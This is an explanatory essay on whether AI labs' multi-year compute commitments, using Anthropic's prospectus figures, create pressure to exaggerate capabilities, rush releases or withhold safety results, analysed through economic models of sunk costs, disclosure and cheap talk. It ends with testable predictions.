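# How committed infrastructure spending shapes what AI labs say about capability and safety

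## What AI labs have committed to spend, and what they claim

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial-intelligence models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and xAI (owned by the rocket company SpaceX) train competing models. Training and running a model takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a lab has to reserve that computing power ("compute") years before it knows what customers will pay for it. Together, the labs and their suppliers have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on buildings, chips, electricity and rented capacity.

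Some critics think sums of this size distort the whole industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Microsoft, Google and Meta need AI to be profitable because they have paid for the boom, and that faith in ever-larger models has produced companies that are becoming too big to fail. That argument leads to a more specific suspicion that a lab with enormous bills might overstate what its models can do, release them sooner, or say less about their dangers. How strong this pressure could be depends partly on how much of the money a lab can still avoid paying, and the headline totals are a poor guide to that.

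### Money spent, money owed and money merely planned

Only a small part of this money is sunk, meaning that a company has already paid it and cannot recover it. The cost of electricity for last year's training run is sunk. Capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, is only partly sunk, because the owner can still sell the chips or rent them out.

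OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The large technology companies have spent far more. They were expected to add $745 billion in 2026 alone (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*).

The rest of the money in the headlines has not yet been spent. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something in the future, such as computing capacity. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes the fee whether or not it uses the capacity. The fee is not a sunk cost, but the buyer can escape it only by renegotiating, reselling the capacity or defaulting. Other contracts let the buyer withdraw, and whatever it would save by withdrawing is an avoidable cost. An announced plan or projection does not commit anyone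 to spending until someone signs a contract under it.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US securities regulator. In the amendment of 10 November, it put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion, or less than 8%, falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. In total, $451.6 billion, about half, falls due before the end of 2030, and substantially all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

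Eight days earlier the total had been $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that, roughly a quarter, came from agreements with termination rights or with conditions still to meet, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A supplier may, for instance, still have to raise the money, secure a site or win regulatory approval. These agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that the same version showed as due in the first 12 months, so almost all of the spending under them falls in later years. Anthropic also estimated a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value, which it left out of the total.

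The contracts with the three big cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, are among the firmest. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimums in the 2 November version:

- Google: at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. If Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference.
- Amazon: at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, on similar terms. Anthropic can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to remedy it.
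- Microsoft: at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033. Anthropic can leave if Microsoft breaches the contract, and can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Even these sums come due only as the cloud companies build and deliver the capacity, so a delay in finishing a data centre also delays payment.

Anthropic's agreements with xAI are much less binding. They could cost Anthropic up to $84.5 billion through 2029, but it can cancel most of that on 90 days' notice, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, which describes the arrangement as a contract at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either party may end on the same notice. At that rate, Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion over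 the notice period. Counting the full $84.5 billion as "locked-in" spending therefore overstates the binding part many times over.

All these figures need dates because they can change quickly. In the September draft, the minimum was $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, and both rose by billions within weeks.

Anthropic can meet its commitments for the next year fairly comfortably. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, a little less than the $70.7 billion due over that year. But it also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, by Sean's account, and its share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Later payments will be a greater strain. If the sums due between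 October 2027 and the end of 2030 fell evenly, they would come to about $117 billion a year, roughly 1.7 times that four-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly, though far less quickly than it has so far.

Labs also have an ordinary business reason to sign early. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The extra compute was one of two main causes of the quarter's operating loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still meet its obligations in a bad year. If Anthropic has kept to that rule, its commitments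 put less pressure on it than the totals suggest. But Amodei said this in December 2025, and Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts the following spring.

### OpenAI, the technology giants and SpaceX

OpenAI's best-known spending figures are projections. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, which was considered moderate at the time. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal projected $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure, about 43% more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the two categories may not match, so part of the gap could come from different definitions. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Projected spending could rise while forecast cash burn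 fell because OpenAI's partners finance much of the building. Some of the projected spending is already under contract. The Information reported in spring 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had committed OpenAI to paying hundreds of billions of dollars for compute.

The largest total commitment comes from companies that build mostly for themselves and for the labs. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) divides the same count into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share was above $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. It had been $902 billion at the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

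This total is an imperfect measure of AI spending because the companies disclose their commitments in different ways, and because it includes some consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion to it would count some capacity twice, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are buying chips and leasing buildings partly to supply Anthropic.

SpaceX appears here as a supplier as well as the owner of a lab, since xAI's data centres earn money from a competitor.

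| Company | Sum | Period | How binding | What pays for it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $900.9bn of purchase and lease obligations | To 2045 | Mostly firm; about a quarter conditional or terminable, on the 2 November figures | Revenue, new shares, supplier credit | EconoTimes, Radar Digital |
| OpenAI | $856bn projected | 2026 to 2030 | A projection that rests partly on signed contracts | Revenue, investors' money, partners' financing | Stan |
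| Alphabet | Over $1tn | Some near-term, some over decades | Signed contracts for equipment, energy and leases | Operating cash, which no longer covers its investment | 凤凰网 |
| Meta | Over $800bn | Up to 30 years | Signed; nearly half is for leases that have not begun | Operating cash, which no longer covers its investment; a share offering of up to $95bn, sought in October | 凤凰网, Radar Digital |
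| Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | The remainder of about $3.2tn | Some near-term, some over decades | Signed purchases and leases | Operating cash and debt; Oracle also plans supplier finance and customer prepayments | 凤凰网 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Up to $84.5bn of capacity for Anthropic | Through 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice | Anthropic's fees; SpaceX also raised $75bn from new shares in June | KSL, CBS News |

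### Who carries the risk

If demand for AI disappoints, Anthropic takes the first loss, and the businesses that use Claude lose very little. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, and many of the company's customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with the company's fixed bills. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

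If the lab cannot pay, the loss passes to the cloud company, which has already built or rented the capacity. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19% of the order backlog at Amazon's cloud division. The risk extends to specialist data-centre firms such as CoreWeave, which borrow to build. If such a firm loses a large customer, it must find another while still repaying its lenders. Shareholders at every stage own only what is left after debts are paid, and their shares can fall long before any default. The Information reported that news of OpenAI's missed targets and other troubles pushed down the shares of Oracle and CoreWeave, both of which depend heavily on OpenAI's success.

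Circular financing shortens this chain. A supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Anthropic's deal with the chip company Broadcom is a clear case. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee each quarter. Instead of cash, Broadcom accepts notes, or promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes can only cover the rent, so Anthropic never receives any money under the agreement. They carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a fee of $1 billion would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year and, if the note ran that long, to $1.56 billion after five.

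Broadcom is therefore both Anthropic's supplier and its creditor. Anthropic gets chips now without spending cash, while Broadcom's shareholders take on the risk that Anthropic will not be able to pay later. Capefearadvisors reports that Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt in a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone sought lenders for that debt, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

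These arrangements are not improper in themselves. The chips are real and Anthropic has published the main terms, though lending by suppliers also fed the telecom boom of the 1990s. But they give a supplier a financial stake in public confidence in the lab. Google can also make $30 billion of the funding conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the public contract. The milestones that Rijo describes concern revenue and chip delivery, so any pressure the contracts put on Anthropic to exaggerate what its models can do is indirect and comes from the need to sell.

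### Capability claims, safety claims and safety transparency

A capability claim is a lab's public statement of what its models can do now or will do by some date. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei saying, in the video that Anthropic showed to prospective shareholders, that "if we do this right" AI could bring "an age of miracles", in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia. The remark gives no date or test, so no result could show it to be false. A score on a named benchmark or a forecast for a specific year is far more useful as evidence.

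A safety claim is a lab's public statement of how dangerous its models are or how well it controls the danger. Safety claims may also concern the company's structure. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, that it is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

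Safety transparency is how fully and promptly a lab publishes its tests, its incidents and changes to its safety policy, and how well others can check what it publishes. It is separate from how reassuring the lab sounds. A lab that calls its model safe but publishes no tests is making a strong safety claim with little transparency. A lab can also be transparent to its own disadvantage, by promptly reporting an alarming failure. The most important documents for safety transparency are the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and the safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards.

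Labs make these statements to several audiences at once, each with different interests. Investors look for growth, and securities law gives them some protection against false statements. Customers want a model that does the work and does not embarrass them. Regulators need to know about the dangers. Staff can leave for a competitor, and Anthropic has created a class of voting stock that employees lose if they do. A public backlash could stop data centre construction, a risk that an investor at Magnetar, which backs CoreWeave, named at a conference held by The Information.

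Anthropic warned in the 2 November prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. An investor can read this as a promise of better products, and a regulator as notice that a dangerous threshold is near. A lab that needs money would have reason to play up the first meaning and play down the second. Because the same statement conveys both, it can be hard to tell how the need for money would affect a lab's wording.

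## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory supports only a much narrower version of the claim that a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars to pay will rush its models out and play down their dangers. The usual starting point is the rule, which Lumen Learning teaches in an introductory economics course, that sunk costs should not affect what a company decides now.

Suppose a lab has spent $5 billion training a model. If it releases the model, it expects to earn $2 billion and lose $3 billion from accidents. It should hold the model back, because releasing it would leave the lab $1 billion poorer. The answer would be the same if training had cost $50 million or $50 billion, since the lab can't recover that money either way.

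Similar reasoning applies to a take-or-pay contract. A rational lab that cannot escape the payments owes the same amount whether it releases a model this month or next. The payments, however large, therefore give it no direct reason to hurry, and any pressure they create must be indirect.

### Exceptions to the sunk-cost rule

Economists allow exceptions to the rule that past spending should not affect decisions. *Mnemonomics*, a 2011 paper on the origins of the sunk-cost bias, applies the rule only to the ideal case of rational people who can process unlimited information. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon go further in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), arguing that it is often rational to respond to past spending because of the information it carries, its effect on reputation, or limits on money and time. A lab that has spent heavily on a training method without success has learned something about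 the method. If it abandons the project, investors may be slower to fund its next one. And a lab that has used up its cash has fewer choices left.

Past spending can also affect competitors. Cabral and Ross show in *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?* that large unrecoverable costs may commit a company to staying in a market, which gives an established competitor less reason to try to drive it out. A lab could sign a long contract partly to discourage such attempts.

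Some people count on sunk costs to settle an argument. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before protesters noticed, because nobody would stop plants that were already being built. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational. That seems slightly too harsh, since finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one, which is a good reason to carry on.

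Al-Najjar, Baliga and Besanko (2008) cite surveys in which most managers in the United States, Britain and Australia counted fixed and sunk costs when setting prices, contrary to textbook advice. They caution that this may have had little effect on the prices themselves. Psychology may add to the pressure on a lab, but the main economic mechanisms do not depend on it.

### What a delay would cost

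The size of the pressure also matters. Anthropic's obligations for the year after 30 September 2026 are $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes, or about $194 million a day. At that rate, about $11.6 billion in payments would come due during a 60-day wait, and about $17.4 billion during a 90-day wait.

Anthropic would owe this money whether or not it waited for safety tests, so waiting would waste only the share spent on computers that stood idle. Most would stay in use, because they could keep serving existing models or run the tests. If 30% stood idle, a share chosen only for illustration, the waste would be about $3.5 billion over 60 days and $5.2 billion over 90. The larger figure is about 4% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September.

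Even 30% may be too high. The expensive short-term purchases that Rijo reported suggest that Anthropic has too few computers, and it could use spare capacity to replace some of those purchases. A delay also would not waste computers that do not exist yet, because the minimum payments that Sean describes are due only on delivery.

This calculation leaves out the revenue that a new model would have brought in. As Kahn points out, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a competitor that releases first may take some of them. The $17.4 billion is therefore an upper bound on the payments that a 90-day delay could waste, not on its total cost. But a lab with no commitments would also lose customers by waiting, so the commitments mainly affect whether a lab can survive the loss. As the commitments grow, they will also make idle time more expensive. At roughly $117 billion a year, the average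 for late 2027 to 2030, a 90-day delay with 30% of capacity idle would waste about $8.7 billion.

Pindyck's *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* explains that a company investing in an unpredictable market gives up the option to wait for new information, and that this lost option is as real a cost as a machine or factory. Similarly, a lab that releases a model before finishing its tests gives up the option to wait for the remaining results.

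The option is worth $5.2 billion to the lab only if the tests might prevent a large enough loss. If they had a 5% chance of averting an accident, the accident would have to cost the lab more than $104 billion to justify the wait. With a 1% chance, it would have to cost more than $520 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but a catastrophe could cost the public far more than that. A lab that cares only about profit will ignore the public's losses unless the law or its customers make it pay for them. This gives labs a reason to release too early, whether their bills are large or small.

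### How a need for money can change behaviour

Fixed payments matter most when a lab does not have the cash to make them. It then has to sell shares or borrow, and the terms depend on what investors believe. Suppose a lab sells shares to raise $20 billion. If investors value the company at $400 billion after the sale, the existing owners give up 5% of it. At $200 billion, they give up 10%. A lab with enough cash can wait for a better price or for investors to accept its view, but a lab that is short of cash and has a payment due next month cannot. The pressure therefore depends much more on how far a lab's bills exceed its cash, and how soon it must raise the difference, than on the total spending it has announced.

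Borrowing creates a different incentive, which is to take risks at the lenders' expense. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described it in their 1976 paper on agency costs, the losses that arise when people manage money for others whose interests differ from their own. A lab that owes its lenders $100 billion, for example, might be worth $110 billion if it is careful. If it rushes out a risky model, it might have an even chance of being worth $200 billion or nothing, an average of $100 billion. The risky choice lowers the lab's expected value by $10 billion, but the shareholders prefer it. Caution leaves them with $10 billion after the lenders are repaid, while the gamble gives them an even chance of $100 billion, worth $50 billion on average. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $100 billion to $50 billion.

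Lenders know this and protect themselves, for instance by charging more interest or imposing conditions on the borrower. The temptation to gamble is also weaker when a company's debts are small compared with its value. If the same lab owed only $10 billion, caution would leave its shareholders with $100 billion and the gamble would leave them with an average of $95 billion, so they would choose caution. Debt is therefore a serious worry at a lab close to insolvency, but a fairly minor one at a lab whose shares are worth many times what it owes.

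Managers may also sacrifice a firm's future to make its present look better. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that they can do this even when investors see through it. Many economists had long doubted that managers would do this, because they expected investors not to be fooled.

In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, for example by neglecting customers whose loyalty would pay off later. This costs them c(b) in earnings next year. Investors cannot see what the managers have done, and they use current earnings to forecast future ones. The managers sell a fraction π of their shares each year, so they care about today's price as well as about the company's future. They keep inflating earnings until

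c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here r is the investors' discount rate, α is the weight that investors give to current earnings in their forecasts, and c′(b) is how much of next year's earnings the managers give up for the last extra dollar of earnings today. If r is 10% and the managers sell no shares, they will give up no more than $1.10 for that dollar, which is a fair exchange at that discount rate. If they sell 10% of their shares and α is 0.5, they will give up about $1.83.

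Investors in this model expect the inflation and subtract it, so they pay the right price on average. Everyone would be better off if nobody inflated, but a manager who stopped alone would lose out, because investors would subtract the same amount from her honest figures. There is some evidence of the same habit inside companies. Rasmusen (1992) describes a survey of people in Fortune 500 firms, in which 80% thought that proposals for new investment overstated future revenue and 59% agreed that the people who evaluate such forecasts generally adjust them downwards.

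Stein treats a need to issue new shares as equivalent to a higher π, and this is the clearest link from a lab's commitments to its public claims. But Stein expects the problem to be milder at start-ups, whose current earnings are a poor guide to their eventual earnings. With α at 0.1 in the example above, managers would give up only $1.34. AI labs resemble start-ups in this respect, so they have fairly little reason to inflate their profits. But investors will look for some other sign of success. Aghion and Stein (2008) study how a firm's strategy interacts with the stock market's choice to reward growth or profit margins. If investors in AI reward benchmark scores and frequent releases, a lab short of money will be tempted to inflate those.

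The sacrifice also has to be hard to see. Investors would notice if a lab stopped building data centres, but probably not if it gave its safety testers two weeks instead of six. Stein does not discuss safety, but the model implies that a lab under pressure would cut safety testing before it cut anything investors could see. It also implies that researchers will struggle to detect these cuts, because managers cut the spending that accounts do not show separately.

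However, investors who ask hard questions about a lab's promised products may make its claims more accurate. Jensen argued in the 1980s that pressure from investors disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money on projects that suit themselves. His 2005 paper *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* argues that this discipline fails when a company's shares cost two or more times what the business is worth. By definition, such a company cannot deliver the results that its price implies, except by luck. If its managers admit this, the board will probably look for someone more optimistic. Managers who instead try to give an impression of growth buy other companies with their overvalued shares and spend too much on risky projects, and some eventually turn to fraud.

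Jensen guesses that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when the stock market valued it at $70 billion. Its managers tried to defend the excess $40 billion, partly by exaggerating the prospects of new ventures, and destroyed the sound business in the process. Jensen also cites a survey of 401 chief financial officers in which about 80% said their companies would cut discretionary spending, such as research or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than 55% said they would delay a project to meet one, even at a small loss of value.

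The survey supports the general idea that managers sacrifice value to please investors, but it does not show that overvaluation is the cause. Enron is also weak evidence, since Jensen chose it knowing how it ended. The theory is hard to apply to AI mainly because nobody outside a lab can be sure that its shares are overvalued. Jensen's test is whether the managers think they cannot meet the expectations built into the share price. A lab whose products keep improving as fast as investors expect has no need to exaggerate, however high its share price.

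### Why companies stay silent, and when silence gives them away

A lab can mislead people without exaggerating, by leaving bad test results unpublished. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why this might not work. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 would then look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, so the students above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and this continues until only the very worst student has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. Applied to AI, it means readers should assume the worst about any test a lab does not report.

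Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in a summary of the literature that companies must be able to prove their results at no cost, and that the audience must know they have results to report. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia relaxed the first assumption. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest model, publishing costs c, and companies publish only if their quality is above a threshold T. A company at the threshold gets T − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets T/2, because people assume it has the average quality of silent companies. The two are equal when T = 2c, so if publishing costs a tenth of the range of quality, the worst 20% of results stay hidden.

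Labs do face this kind of harm from publishing, because a detailed account of a weakness may help criminals or competitors. But financial pressure can make a lab more open, provided that investors reward the quality it is reporting on. Suppose a lab needs investors so badly that its valuation matters twice as much to it, while the harm from publishing stays the same. The harm then matters half as much relative to the valuation, and the hidden share falls from 20% to 10%.

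*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds that costs do not always prevent unravelling. When very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that companies with merely poor news will publish it despite the cost. This could well apply to AI, where the worst outcomes are extreme. The paper also estimates its model on managers' earnings forecasts and finds a substantial number of negative surprises, which the older models cannot explain. Smith suggests that managers volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for candour, because they fear lawsuits, or because the news will affect how customers and competitors behave.

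Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not harm the business itself. Dye argued that outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose, so a company with bad test results can pass for one that has not run the test.

The share of results that stays hidden is easy to work out if quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1. Let q be the probability that a company holds test results, and suppose that companies with results publish them only if they are better than some threshold t. The silent companies are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all companies has no results, and their average quality is 1/2. Another share, qt, has results below t, with an average quality of t/2. Since outsiders cannot tell them apart, they judge every silent company by the average of the mixture:

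[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing, which reveals its quality as t, and by staying silent. So this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability that a company holds results (q) | Results that stay hidden (t) | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding results |
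|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

Compulsory testing therefore makes silence rarer and more incriminating, even if no law compels a lab to publish the results. Most silent companies have no result to hide when half of all companies have run a test, but nine in ten are concealing one when 99% have. This works only if outsiders know that the test took place. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information. A legal duty to publish would go further, but Dye (2013) expects companies to weigh the penalty and the chance of detection before complying.

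Dye's formula has no term for debt, cash or data centres, so it predicts that any company that cares about its market price hides the same share of results, whether it owes hundreds of billions of dollars or nothing. Finding that a heavily committed lab withheld a bad result would therefore not show that its commitments were the reason. The model also assumes that whatever a company publishes is true, so it covers withholding results but not exaggerating them.

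Silence may work even better on a regulator than on investors. An investor can pay a slightly lower price for a slightly worse company, but a regulator often has only a few options, such as allowing a model or banning it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences with few options. For example, a regulator might allow any model with an expected safety of at least 0.4. If every lab is silent, the regulator expects each model to have the average safety, 0.5, and allows them all. The safest lab then gains nothing by publishing its results, so no lab starts the unravelling.

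### One statement, two audiences

Many of AI labs' public statements are hard to prove or disprove. Economists call such statements cheap talk when they are free to make and nobody can verify or enforce them. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines when people should believe cheap talk. Its examples include a company that wants its bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its trade union to think it is not. Neither should believe what the company tells it in private. But if the company has to tell both the same thing in public, a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, so the company may do best to be honest.

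AI labs are in a similar position if investors want powerful models and regulators want safe ones. Suppose a lab's new model is either powerful and dangerous or weak and safe, and only the lab knows which. The table gives invented figures for what the lab gains by telling each audience the truth instead of the opposite.

| The model is | Gain from honesty with investors | Gain from honesty with regulators | Total when both hear the same statement |
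|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Weak and safe | −2 | +4 | +2 |

In private, a lab with a weak model would lie to investors and a lab with a dangerous one would lie to regulators, so neither audience could trust what it heard. In public, either lab does better by being honest, because what it gains with one audience exceeds what it loses with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

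Suppose the lab has large payments coming due, so investors' opinions matter three times as much. The figures for investors become +15 and −6, and the totals become +12 and −2. A lab with a weak model now does better by calling it powerful and accepting stricter regulation. Investors who understand this will stop believing any lab that makes the claim, even if it is telling the truth. If regulators matter twice as much instead, the totals become −1 and +6, and the lab with the dangerous model has a reason to lie.

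A need for money might lead labs to exaggerate both the power and the danger of their models. This is nearly the opposite of the usual suspicion that labs understate danger, and it makes alarming statements hard to interpret. A lab that warns investors about the dangers of its own models may be speaking honestly against its own interests, or it may be advertising how powerful the models are.

The result assumes that more powerful models are also more dangerous. A lab can try to escape the dilemma by claiming that its model is powerful but under control, which would please both audiences if they believed it. The conclusions also change with the details of the economic model. In Farrell and Gibbons' version, a lab that would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of speaker instead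 of two and found cases where private statements are credible and public ones are not. *Going Public* (2026), which models a person who needs several others to agree to a project, proves that public messages can achieve any outcome that private ones can. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* provides some evidence, from a laboratory experiment, that adding a second audience changes what real people communicate.

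### Customers who pay for safety

Customers provide most of a lab's revenue, and they have their own reasons to want safe models. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice may lose its reputation, so it should be willing to pay more for a model that does this less often. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how strong this incentive is.

The economic model has one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, for example on extra training data. It then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses can pay for more safety training of their own before they compete for consumers. They bear all the costs of accidents, so the provider cares about safety only because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

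Accidents become rarer as safety training increases, but each further addition helps less. Tsoy finds that a business will keep investing until the provider's contribution and its own reach a combined level of

k = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

In this formula, b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, A is how strongly the business's profits depend on its costs, λ is the price of the extra training, and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 1, a fourfold rise in the cost of accidents doubles the level of safety the business wants. Businesses spend less when the provider spends more, but total spending never falls.

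Competition generally pushes the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits. The provider also has an incentive to invest in safety, but it may invest too little because it pays the whole cost of making its model safer while bargaining leaves part of the benefit with its customers. It invests more if it has greater bargaining power or more customers. It also invests more when customers pay by subscription than when they pay by usage. This matters for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. A legal minimum for safety never lowers total investment in the model, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

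Tsoy's model does not include fixed payments for computing. Adding them would reduce the provider's profit by the same amount whatever it spent on safety, so the most profitable level of safety would not change. The payments could affect only whether the provider stayed in business. The sunk-cost rule would therefore apply here too, unless the provider ran so short of cash that it could not pay for safety work it knew to be profitable.

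Tsoy's conclusions cover everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice. The model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare omits accidents' harm to consumers. It also assumes that AI does not let one business drive out its competitors, which may prove wrong. Within those limits, the paper makes a good argument that a lab seeking revenue will want its models to be reliable. It gives much less reassurance about rare disasters whose victims are not the lab's customers.

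### Predictions to test

Some of these mechanisms would have opposite effects, but together they suggest what evidence to expect if spending commitments distort what labs say and do.

- Pressure should depend on how much money a lab needs to raise soon, and not on its total commitments. If labs with plenty of cash exaggerate as much as labs that are running short, the bills are probably not the cause.
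- Exaggeration should be worst shortly before a lab sells shares or borrows, and in claims that nobody can check until later. It would count against the theory if labs' forecasts were no less accurate at those times than at others.
- Labs short of money should cut safety work that outsiders cannot see before they cut anything visible. Stable budgets and testing times through a cash shortage would be strong evidence to the contrary, though labs rarely publish either.
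- A lab in Anthropic's present position can afford to wait two or three months. If heavily committed labs do pause for that long, their commitments cannot be forcing them to release. If they refuse even short delays, fear of competitors is a better explanation than the cost of idle computers.
- Labs that need investors more than they fear regulators should talk up the power of their models even when this makes them sound dangerous. A frightening warning is therefore weak evidence of candour. Publishing a failure that makes a model look both unsafe and less capable is much better evidence, because it pleases nobody.
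- Labs should withhold fewer results once outsiders know which tests they have run. If they go on withholding as much as before, the cost of publishing is probably a bigger obstacle than doubt about whether they hold results.
- Labs should do more to prevent failures that annoy paying customers than to prevent catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people. A lab that spends heavily on the second without any legal duty to do so is acting on something besides profit.

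## Experiments on sunk costs, and safety records under financial pressure

Psychologists have tested for about fifty years whether people follow the economic rule of ignoring sunk costs. On average people do not, but the effect is much less reliable than its fame suggests. Studies of airlines, factories and mines are closer to the situation of AI labs, because they measure how safe companies were when money was short.

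### Theatre tickets and a half-finished aircraft

In one of the ten experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), people spent their own money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. This is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect than it looks, because the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one. Arkes and Blumer also used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The result would have missed the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided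 test. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical review of the field, quotes the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues, who complained that the paper did not explain why it split the season in half and said they knew of no replication. The complaint is a little unfair, because Arkes and Blumer did say that they expected the effect to differ between the halves, though that is a weak reason for the split.

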